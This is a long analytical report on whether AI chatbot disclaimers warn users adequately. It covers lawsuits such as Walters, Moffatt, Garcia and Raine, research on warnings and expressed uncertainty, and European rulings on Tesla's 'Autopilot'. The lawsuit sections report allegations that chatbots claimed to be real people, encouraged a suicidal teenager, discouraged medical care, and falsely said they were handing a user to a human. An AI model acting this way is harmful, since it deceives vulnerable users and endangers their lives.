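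Disclaimers would help patients most if they appeared with the worst answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this on ten invented eye cases. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often its answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that disclaimers can appear on some answers and not others without helping patients spot the dangerous ones.

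### Walters v. OpenAI

General notices have helped a developer in court when the reader clearly understood them. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. Several attempts failed before ChatGPT produced a false allegation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been involved in embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters had no part in the case. He sued OpenAI in Georgia, apparently the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

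Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds, and the notices mattered most to the first. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the person (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the summary that way. She noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gives inaccurate information (MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025). Her other two grounds were that OpenAI had not been at fault and that Walters could not recover damages.

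Riehl had much more reason to doubt ChatGPT's answer than a general notice gave him. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots invent things, and knew that this version's information stopped before the lawsuit began. ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it, which was a specific reason to distrust its summary. Within 90 minutes he knew the summary was false.

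The ruling therefore only weakly supports the idea that a standing notice protects a developer regardless of who reads the answer. For example, a manager might look up a job applicant, get a similar accusation, and reject the applicant. The manager would see the same notice as Riehl but might have no other reason to doubt the answer.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the same site that correctly said the policy did not cover claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the claim.

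In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed to a page on the site that had the correct information, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation, the claim that failed in *Benavides*, because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

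The two decisions need not conflict, because they address different questions. Judge Cason asked whether a reader in Riehl's position would take the words as fact. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt had taken them as fact, and asked whether a customer had to check them before relying on them. The relationships also differed, since Riehl was using a general tool to research someone else's lawsuit, while Moffatt was asking an airline about its own refunds, which it should know as well as anyone.

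The tribunal didn't mention any notice on Air Canada's chatbot. A notice reading "answers may be wrong" would have given the airline a better argument, but Moffatt would still have had to guess which answers were wrong. The notice "Check the bereavement page before you book" would have been much stronger. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a contract can override a chatbot's promise.

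### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The words "can make mistakes" describe errors such as a false statement about a fare, but the suits over harm to users mostly concern dangers that a reader would not guess from those words.

Character.AI is an app for talking with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it at 14, became deeply attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The app displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up. But according to the allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), many characters insisted when asked that they were real people, and the app showed moving dots as if someone were typing. One character Sewell used was presented as a licensed therapist.

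A user who believed the reminder that the characters weren't real therefore had to disbelieve the conversation. Even then, the user might not have been safe from dependence, which Garcia's case was about, because people can become attached to someone they know is fictional.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including the failure-to-warn claim, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads*. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, a ruling that could have given the company a First Amendment defence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving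 teen suicide* (2026) reports that the settlements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. No jury considered whether the reminder was an adequate warning.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their product liability claims include failure to warn. They allege that OpenAI knew the chatbot could foster dependence and engage with suicidal thinking, and that parents would have kept a closer watch if they had been told.

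*AI Product Liability*, a page on the anonymous website AI Standard of Care, quotes a passage saying that OpenAI denies the allegations and blames Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI's answer to the complaint cited terms of use that required minors to have a parent's consent, banned using the service for self-harm, and had users agree not to treat its output as their sole source of truth.

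Those terms are rules and disclaimers, so a parent who read them all would learn what Adam wasn't supposed to do with ChatGPT, but not what ChatGPT might do in a long conversation with a distressed teenager. OpenAI's claim that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times is a better argument, because those messages were specific and well timed. His parents allege that the chatbot nonetheless continued the conversation and encouraged him, which would have made the referrals easy to ignore, much as McGee ignored alerts from a car that he expected to brake. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted text and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, having the chatbot stop such conversations may matter more than improving the wording of its warnings.

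Proving that a warning would have changed the outcome will be hard, as it was in *Benavides*. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs in a related suit over Zane Shamblin's death allege that an adequate warning about psychological dependency would have made him more sceptical and prompted real-world help. They also allege that ChatGPT displayed a message that it was handing him over to a human when nobody was there. Such a false safety message could be worse than none, since a user may stop looking for help elsewhere.

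Raine's case is still far from trial. The court coordinated it with similar suits in February 2026 and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that there were about two dozen suits by July, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team in August. Four more suits, filed on 14 October, will probably join the coordinated cases.

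### When the cautions stop

EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes *Winters v. OpenAI*, a 2026 suit. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician, but later dropped that advice, played down his symptoms and encouraged him to ignore relatives who wanted him to get care. In July 2025 he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that his doctors attributed the embolism to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice.

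The main risk of cautions that vary is that users who have seen a chatbot tell them to call a doctor may take the absence of that advice as a sign that they don't need one. In the florist's example, the absence of a notice was good evidence that an answer was right, because only one in 86 answers without the notice was wrong. But if cautions fade because a conversation has become long and friendly, their absence is not evidence that the answers are right, and a notice that never changes would be less misleading.

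### The missing ruling

No court appears to have decided yet whether a general notice is an adequate warning about a chatbot. A federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, may produce a ruling on this before the San Francisco suits do. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions and that OpenAI failed to warn of the risks. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit because of a parallel case in state court. He refused on 13 April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned which court should hear the dispute and did not address the warnings.

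When a court does reach the question, the answer will probably depend on the danger. "Can make mistakes" gives users fair notice that a date or citation may be wrong, so someone who files an unchecked citation in court has little ground for complaint. The phrase is very poor notice that a chatbot may agree with a user's delusion for weeks, because a deluded user is unlikely to recognise the agreement as a mistake.

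The same notice matters in the suits that eight states filed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that, besides making claims about children's safety, the attorneys general accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". OpenAI can argue that its notice qualifies that claim without contradicting it, since a reliable adviser still makes mistakes. But the notice tells people only that errors happen. Bad tax advice is among the harms the states describe, and people who read both statements would still have to guess whether ChatGPT gets one tax question in 1,000 wrong or one in ten.

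## Whether warnings and disclaimers change what people believe and do

A developer can rely on a notice to correct its claims only if people absorb it. Researchers have studied how often people absorb notices about cigarettes, contracts, dentists' advertisements and cars, and more recently chatbots. Most small print has very little effect, but some warnings do change behaviour, only partly because they are better worded.

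### Five stages

To protect someone, a notice has to get through five stages: the person sees it, reads it, understands it, believes it and acts on it. Some people drop out at each stage. Suppose the bookkeeping company puts "Check every return before you file it" in a welcome email to 1,000 customers, with these invented rates:

| Stage | Share of remaining customers who pass | Customers left |
|---|---|---|
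| See the notice | 60% | 600 |
| Read it | 50% | 300 |
| Understand it | 80% | 240 |
| Believe it matters for them | 70% | 168 |
| Act on it | 60% | about 101 |

Only about one customer in ten acts on the line, even though none of these rates looks very low by itself. Improving a single stage helps less than a designer might hope. Even if the company made the line so prominent that 90% of customers saw it, about 151 would act on it.

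Even 101 is probably too high an estimate of the notice's effect, because careful people are more likely both to read notices and to check a tax return without one. If 40 of the 101 would have checked anyway, the notice changed what 61 people did. An experiment on notices therefore needs a control group, as a copy test does.

Deception law is mostly concerned with the first four stages, because it asks what people believed. A failure-to-warn claim also depends on the last.

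### Terms that hardly anyone opens

In the best-known study of how many people open online terms, published in 2014, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too quickly to have read more than a small part.

Displaying the terms at sign-up does little to make people read them carefully. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters of the students skipped the privacy policy. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that take at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed a clause that made users pay for the service with their first-born child.

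Students joining a free website have little at stake, and someone handing over her tax return may take more care. But the rate that Bakos and colleagues measured would have to rise a hundredfold to reach 20%. A better argument for terms of service is that a few readers can protect everyone else. Someone noticed Microsoft's line about Copilot being for entertainment, and it spread on social media, but more than five months after the terms took effect.

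### Disclosures that backfire

People see a disclaimer when it is moved into the advertisement, but they may still misunderstand it. In a 2012 review, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong found 18 experiments relevant to disclaimers that governments require in advertising. The disclaimers increased confusion in all 18. In the 15 that also measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions, the disclaimers were ineffective or harmful.

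Green and Armstrong also ran an experiment on a Florida rule that required dentists who advertised certain credentials to state that the awarding body lacked official recognition. They showed 317 people advertisements for two dentists, only one of whom had credentials in implant dentistry. People who saw the disclaimer were more likely to recommend the dentist without the credentials. The disclaimer was true, but readers apparently counted it against the better-qualified dentist.

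The researchers ran that experiment for a court case about the disclaimer, so its results call for some caution. The review also covers wording that officials imposed, which advertisers have little incentive to make clear. The review is therefore weaker evidence against short qualifications that advertisers write themselves, such as "per five-hour session".

Disclosure can leave people worse off even when they understand it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in 2005 with jars of coins. Students guessed how much money was in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with help from advisers who could examine it closely. Some of the advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough,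 and their average guess was about $18, compared with about $17 for those who didn't know.

The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Similarly, an executive at an AI company might feel freer to say that its agent replaces an accountant because the lawyers have put a disclaimer in the terms of service. That is a guess, since Cain and colleagues studied conflicts of interest. Later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein are somewhat encouraging, because advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest often did so when they would have had to disclose it. A company that had to print its error rate beside its headline might likewise write a more modest headline.

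### Warnings that worked

Warnings about physical danger have a better record. In 1997 Eli Cox and colleagues combined experiments that compared people who had seen a product warning with people who hadn't, and found that warnings made safe behaviour more common on average. In 2004 Jennifer Argo and Kelley Main published separate meta-analyses for several stages of people's response to warnings. Vivid design helped people notice a warning, but whether they obeyed it depended on how much effort that took. For example, people handling chemicals are more likely to put on gloves that are within reach than gloves in another room.

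Some of the strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of cigarette warnings that Noel Brewer and colleagues published in 2016. For four weeks, 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina brought in their cigarettes, and the researchers labelled the packs. Half the smokers got packs with pictures of smoking's harms on the front and back, and the other half got packs with a text warning on the side. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end of the trial, 5.7% of the picture group had gone at least a week without smoking, compared with 3.8% of the text group.

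These effects are modest, but they are changes in behaviour despite a strong addiction. Oddly, the pictures hardly changed what smokers believed about their own risk. They worked more by holding people's attention, upsetting them and making them think about the harm. So a warning can work without taking people through the five stages in order, by reminding them of something they already believe just as they are about to do the dangerous thing.

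Like a cigarette warning, a chatbot's notice is visible when it is needed, and users see it at least as often as smokers see their packs. But a cigarette warning shows a particular disease, while "can make mistakes" doesn't specify any harm. The pack also carries no competing message from the manufacturer that smoking is safe. Leaving a cigarette in the pack is hard but takes no skill, whereas checking a tax return properly takes an hour and some knowledge of tax, which the florist was paying the agent to spare her. A warning about invented deductions would reduce that work, because she could check only the deductions.

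### What drivers infer from a name

Few people drop out at the early stages when the message is a product name, because buyers can't avoid seeing it. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, asked more than 2,000 American drivers about five driver-assistance systems with similar abilities, giving them only the names. With "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist". About 6% thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

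The 15-point gap is about what a party would hope for in a copy test. However, the survey may have measured more than the effect of the name "Autopilot". Many drivers had heard of Tesla's Autopilot from news reports and from Musk, while few had heard of "Traffic Jam Assist", so Tesla could fairly object that the survey measured its fame. In a deception case, that objection would help Tesla less than it might seem, because much of the fame came from Tesla's own statements to the public.

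The survey also left out everything a buyer would learn later. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity set up by the American motoring organisation AAA, came closer to testing that in 2020. Its researchers described the same real system to two groups under invented names. They told one group about "AutonoDrive" and stressed what it could do, and told the other about "DriveAssist" and stressed its limits and the driver's duties. People in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to overestimate the system, and said they would be more willing to do things like eat or use a phone while it was on. About 42% of them thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group.

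The AutonoDrive group heard broadly accurate information, so the emphasis was enough to mislead some of them. That is good evidence for judging a message as a whole. The experiment doesn't show whether correct information undoes the effect of a name, because the researchers changed the name and the information together. Testing that would have required a third group that heard the name "AutonoDrive" and all the system's limits.

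Experience with the car doesn't reliably correct the mistake either. A 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of three systems found that 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, although they must have seen Tesla's reminders to pay attention many times. The figure was 53% for Cadillac's Super Cruise and only 12% for Nissan's ProPilot Assist. That gap is more likely due to Super Cruise letting drivers take their hands off the wheel than to the names, since "Super Cruise" sounds no more like a self-driving car than "ProPilot" does. People may judge a product's abilities more by what it lets them do than by its name or manual.

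### Fixed notices on AI answers

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own notice by giving 186 medical students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, ChatGPT supposedly disagreed and explained why the other was right. Half the students saw the notice displayed prominently with that advice. Those students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for students who saw no notice.

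The title slightly overstates the result. The students were already reluctant to follow ChatGPT, so the notice could not have made them much more cautious. The margin of error was also wide enough that the notice could have halved or doubled the odds of switching. And because the researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous, the trial can't show whether the notice helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

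That distinction is important because a notice that makes people distrust every answer isn't much use. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) measured both over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (ignoring right advice). Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and guessed the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions wrong about half the time.

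One group saw the AI's advice alone. Another saw it with a fixed disclaimer containing instructions to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A third saw it with the model's most uncertain words highlighted. A fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

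| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when switching did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Fixed disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implied answers cut over-reliance the most, but people who saw them also seemed to reject more good advice. Of the three, only the disclaimer produced a significantly better balance between these effects. This is the best result in the literature for a fixed notice, and people who think disclaimers deserve more weight can fairly cite it.

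This result is fragile, though. On the jar task, the disclaimer didn't significantly improve the balance, however the researchers defined following the advice. Participants saw the disclaimer at most four times, and Bo and colleagues warned that its effect might fade with longer use. Participants had also worked out their own answers first, which the florist can't do with her tax return. Even with the disclaimer, they followed 44% of the advice they should have ignored.

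Changing a disclaimer's position or formatting may not help much. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) found no significant difference between a disclaimer in a banner at the top, in bold at the end, or in ordinary type. But the study had only 52 participants, most of them highly educated, and relied on their own ratings of how much the disclaimer influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so the ratings are weak evidence of its actual effect.

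Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this research and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures that organisations could easily adopt. In one of the experiments they cover, a warning about AI lowered people's trust in AI as a source, but the AI's false statements influenced them just as much. People were better at catching errors when they had a description of where the system tends to fail.

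### Doubt inside the answer

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself, where people can see it without looking at a separate notice. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions and gave most of them answers from an AI search engine, half of them wrong. In one version, the AI began some answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", and in another it used impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but".

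| What people had | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person version made a statistically significant difference. It improved accuracy by about nine points, which is a lot for three or four words. But people did at least as well with no AI at all, so the expressed doubt only made up for harm the AI's wrong answers had done. This doesn't mean that AI search makes people worse at medical questions in general, because the AI was designed to be unusually bad.

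Small changes in how an answer expresses confidence can greatly change how often people accept it. In an experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people accepted 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". They also accepted 92% of answers that began "I'm quite sure it's" but only 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", though most writers would treat these two phrases as interchangeable. A developer that wanted people to double-check an answer would have to test the exact wording.

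Formal confidence ratings seem to have less influence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug, most of them with a rating or a note about sources. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of the drug five times too high. People judged answers with high ratings slightly more accurate than answers with low ones (3.77 versus 3.62). They found it very hard to spot errors unaided, scoring wrong answers at 3.63 and right ones at 3.78.

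The differences between the types of rating disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, but this matters little because nobody needs a confidence rating for an answer they have already checked. Warren and colleagues found something more worrying when they interviewed eight users. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being right, but one thought high confidence meant that the AI had already verified the answer and she didn't need to. She would therefore read a label meant to prompt caution as a capability claim.

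Explanations make a chatbot's answers look finished. In an experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, they made users rely more on the answers, whether these were right or wrong. Links to sources, which give people a way to check an answer, reduced reliance on the wrong ones.

### Telling people something they don't know

A notice can get through the first four stages and still change nothing if people already knew the information in it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. The conversation moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label that the content was AI-generated. Afterwards, 97.8% of the people who had seen the label remembered it,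 but nearly everyone in the unlabelled group had also realised they were talking to an AI.

Another group saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for the policy and hide that aim. That cut the effect to 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested disclosures about identity and motive, so their numbers don't carry over to disclaimers about ability. But for those disclaimers too, proof that users saw a notice, or even remember it, is probably weak evidence that it corrected anything. Even a good notice may have a limited effect, since people who had just read that the chatbot was trying to persuade them still moved about half as far.

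Most Americans already know that AI can make mistakes, which is what ChatGPT's notice tells them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About 70% said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said that it never does. Some wanted to know how often AI is wrong and on which subjects, but the notice doesn't include that information.

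The survey also asked people to mark phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. "Verify the results" got four favourable marks for each unfavourable one, while "AI can make mistakes" got only 1.5. Kelley and colleagues, who work for Google and the Ad Council, recommend fewer vague reminders and more advice on how to check. That seems sensible, but whether people like a notice is a poor measure of whether it works. A warning may work even if people dislike it, as smokers presumably disliked the pictures on cigarette packs. They also suggest reminding users that AI keeps improving, because people liked phrases such as "constantly improving", but including that phrase would make a notice partly an advertisement.

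Among people who answered a question about checking AI output, about 75% said they do so at least sometimes. They may well be exaggerating how often they check. In the medical search experiment, people said they had used the linked sources for about two thirds of their answers, but they had clicked on a link for only about a third. Kim and colleagues suggest that some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source.

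### Seeing the same notice every day

Nearly all of these experiments lasted less than an hour, while people use chatbots for months. Research on computer security suggests that the effect of a notice wears off. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people get used to repeated warnings, and that varying a warning's appearance slows this down. In a three-week field experiment that Anthony Vance and colleagues published in 2018, phone users increasingly ignored security warnings that always looked the same, but this happened much less when the design kept changing.

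*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a more demanding alternative, a browser tool that has a second AI read each chatbot answer and flag problems such as flattery or likely fabrications. 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude had the tool running invisibly during ordinary use for a week, and for another week they could see the flags. Unlike the fixed notice, these flags were specific and appeared next to the answer they concerned.

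Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of what can go wrong with AI. But Elangovan and colleagues found that this awareness didn't necessarily lead to a visible change in how people used the chatbots. One possible reason is that the tool flagged 44% of answers in the second week, or about 34 for each user. At that rate, a specific warning starts to resemble a constant one. Another possible reason is that the tool's judgments were often debatable. In a trial run, they matched the researchers' judgments about whether a conversation contained any problem only 75% of the time.

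The study was small and had no control group without flags in the second week, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Its users may also have paid more attention than most people would, since they earned a bonus for rating the flags. Even so, the study gives a reason not to assume that people who say a notice made them more aware will behave differently.

### Disclaimers against a demonstration

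The florist saw a launch video and heard an executive's promise before she could have read any disclaimer. Hardly any of these experiments put people in her position. Most show participants a notice and an answer with no advertising beforehand, and present AI companies' products without their marketing. Blanchard and colleagues point out that promoting a tool as reliable can suppress the doubt a disclaimer is meant to raise. This is plausible, and the AAA Foundation's study supports it, but it still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Blanchard and colleagues also note that field studies of organisations' own AI advisers are rare.

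The closest evidence comes from the FTC's research on testimonials. A testimonial is a little like a demonstration, because it shows one success and can lead people to expect the same. The FTC tested a clear and prominent "Results not typical", and then a blunter statement that the results came from a few people and that readers were unlikely to match them. Neither did enough to stop people from taking the results as representative. In its 2009 endorsement guides, the agency concluded that such disclaimers are unlikely to work, though advertisers could still prove otherwise with their own tests.

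Those were written advertisements for ordinary consumer products. A live demonstration might be harder to correct because people trust what they have watched, or easier because many people now know that technology companies rehearse their launches.

Researchers could use the bookkeeping agent to test whether a disclaimer changes what people do. They would show half of a group of small-business owners the launch video and the executive's promise, and give the other half a plain description of the agent. Some people in each half would also get the sentence "The agent made a serious error in 38 of 100 test jobs". Everyone would then receive a finished tax return with an invented deduction in it, and the researchers would count how many people found the deduction before filing. If the sentence helped only the people who had read the plain description, the company's own promotion would be cancelling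 its disclaimer.

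## Overall impression in European, British, Canadian and Australian law

How much a disclaimer counts depends partly on how careful a reader is assumed to be. Courts and regulators in the European Union, Britain, Canada and Australia start from the impression of the whole message, as American ones do, but they assume different kinds of readers. The EU standard is a reasonably alert reader, while Quebec's is a trusting reader in a hurry.

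### The European Union's average consumer

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) sets the test that national laws must follow. A company misleads people if it gives false information, or if its message would probably deceive an average consumer in any other way, including through its "overall presentation", so accurate statements can still break the law. The deception must also be likely to change a decision about the product, which is close to the American requirement of materiality. The deception can concern the product's risks, expected results, or test results, so the directive covers both demonstrations and benchmark scores.

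Small print matters mainly under a separate rule on omissions. A company breaks that rule if it hides important information or gives it in an "unclear, unintelligible, ambiguous or untimely manner". Disclosure is untimely if a customer first learns of a limit inside the product, after paying. But courts must allow for the space and time available and any steps the company took to inform people elsewhere, so a developer has a better excuse for leaving a limit out of a six-second video than out of a web page.

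An authority can stop a misleading practice without proving intent, negligence or loss. It can also make the company produce evidence for a factual claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or weak. The FTC's rule is stricter about timing, because it requires the company to have the evidence before the advertisement runs.

The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Judges decide how such a person would typically react, and under the directive this is "not a statistical test". A survey showing that 20% of people misunderstood a claim is therefore weaker evidence than it might be in America, where misleading a significant minority is enough.

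Critics have long complained that this consumer does not resemble real shoppers. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) describe how, in *Compass Banca*, a dispute over loans sold together with insurance, an Italian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the idea should go beyond the perfectly rational *homo economicus*. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, reads the November 2024 judgment as letting courts take cognitive biases into account. But the Court of Justice held that a practice falls outside the ban if it would mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer", as quoted by Luzak (2025) in *European “consumer” notion*. A lawyer could now argue that even an alert viewer gives too much weight to a vivid demonstration, but would still have to show this for the particular audience.

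The directive protects only people buying for private purposes, so it does not cover the florist, who bought the bookkeeping agent for her shop. A separate EU directive from 2006 covers advertising that misleads businesses. The 2005 directive also does not cover messages to investors, such as annual reports.

### Tesla's "Autopilot" in Munich

German courts applied this test to Tesla's advertising and reached opposite results. In Germany, no public authority polices unfair advertising in general. Ottofülling (2025) explains in *Automotive Fallrechtspraxis unter wettbewerbsrechtlichen Aspekten* that competitors and private associations do this by suing. One of these associations, the business-funded Wettbewerbszentrale, sued Tesla in 2019. Ottofülling has worked there for three decades.

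The case concerned Tesla's online order page for the Model 3. Tesla listed "Autopilot" as included and sold a package called "full potential for autonomous driving". The package included a function that brought a parked car to its owner ("Unbelievable, but true!"), and Tesla promised automatic driving in towns "by the end of the year". At the bottom of the page, Tesla stated that the active functions needed a driver's supervision and did not make the car autonomous.

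In July 2020 the Munich regional court ruled against Tesla on every claim. Its judgment, LG München I's *Irreführende Werbeaussagen über Fahrassistenzsysteme eines Pkw* (2020), found that the page as a whole suggested the car could drive itself and could legally do so in Germany. The judges also considered "Autopilot" and the other phrases separately, because each had its own meaning. They gave no weight to Tesla's survey, in which 98% of respondents did not associate "Autopilot" with full autonomy, because all the respondents drove Teslas. The judges relied instead on their own understanding as potential car buyers, the method Kraft objected to when the FTC's commissioners used it.

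The court found the wording of Tesla's note at the bottom of the page inadequate, so it didn't decide whether customers would notice it. It expected more clarity for an expensive product, and more still where a misunderstanding could cause a crash. Tesla didn't identify the "currently activated functions" in the note, and went on to discuss "autonomy functions" that would need billions of kilometres of proof. It also told customers that legal approval might take longer depending on *Rechtsprechung* (court rulings). That was probably a mistranslation of "jurisdiction", and the judges pointed out that German courts don't approve self-driving cars. The judges were perhaps a little harsh, since the note's opening sentence was fairly plain, but Tesla followed it with three confusing ones.

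Tesla also relied on its manual, the touchscreen messages and the briefing at handover. The court replied that customers got these after buying the car, so the information could not correct an impression formed beforehand. Other explanations on Tesla's website didn't count either, because the order page had no asterisk or other pointer leading customers to them.

Munich's higher regional court reversed most of this in October 2021. According to Basic Thinking (2022), a German technology site, the court held that Tesla's audience understood that its cars "neither can nor may" drive autonomously in Germany. autoevolution's *Tesla Allowed Advertising of Autopilot and FSD in Germany* reports that only the promise for "the end of the year" remained banned, and that Tesla changed it to "in the near future". On 28 July 2022, the Federal Court of Justice rejected the association's attempt to appeal,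 according to Silicon UK's *Tesla Allowed To Continue Autonomous Driving Advertising In Germany*.

The two courts disagreed mainly about the audience. The lower court had in mind ordinary people shopping for a car, while the higher court had in mind people who already knew the technology's limits. The German survey that Judge Bloom cited partly supports the higher court's view, since few drivers in it thought the car could drive itself. But the reports of the appeal ruling don't cover George McGee's milder mistake of expecting the car to brake for a parked vehicle.

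The surviving ban also had a slightly odd effect, because Tesla replaced "by the end of the year", the only promise that customers could check, with one too vague to verify.

Tesla later fared worse in France under the same directive. In June 2025 the French consumer authority, the DGCCRF, ordered it to stop misleading people about its cars' ability to drive themselves. The company had four months to comply before facing a penalty of €50,000 a day. The Munich outcome is therefore a poor guide to what "Autopilot" may mean elsewhere in Europe.

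Buyers can also use contract law when a system doesn't work. Silicon UK reports that a Munich court ordered Tesla in 2022 to refund most of the price of a Model X because Autopilot did not reliably recognise obstacles and sometimes braked for no reason. Tesla argued that the system wasn't meant for city traffic, but the court said drivers couldn't be expected to keep switching it on and off.

### Warnings about invented answers in Italy

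In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek under the rules on unfair practices, alleging that it hadn't warned users clearly enough that its chatbot might invent information. The AGCM had closed the case by early January 2026, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings.

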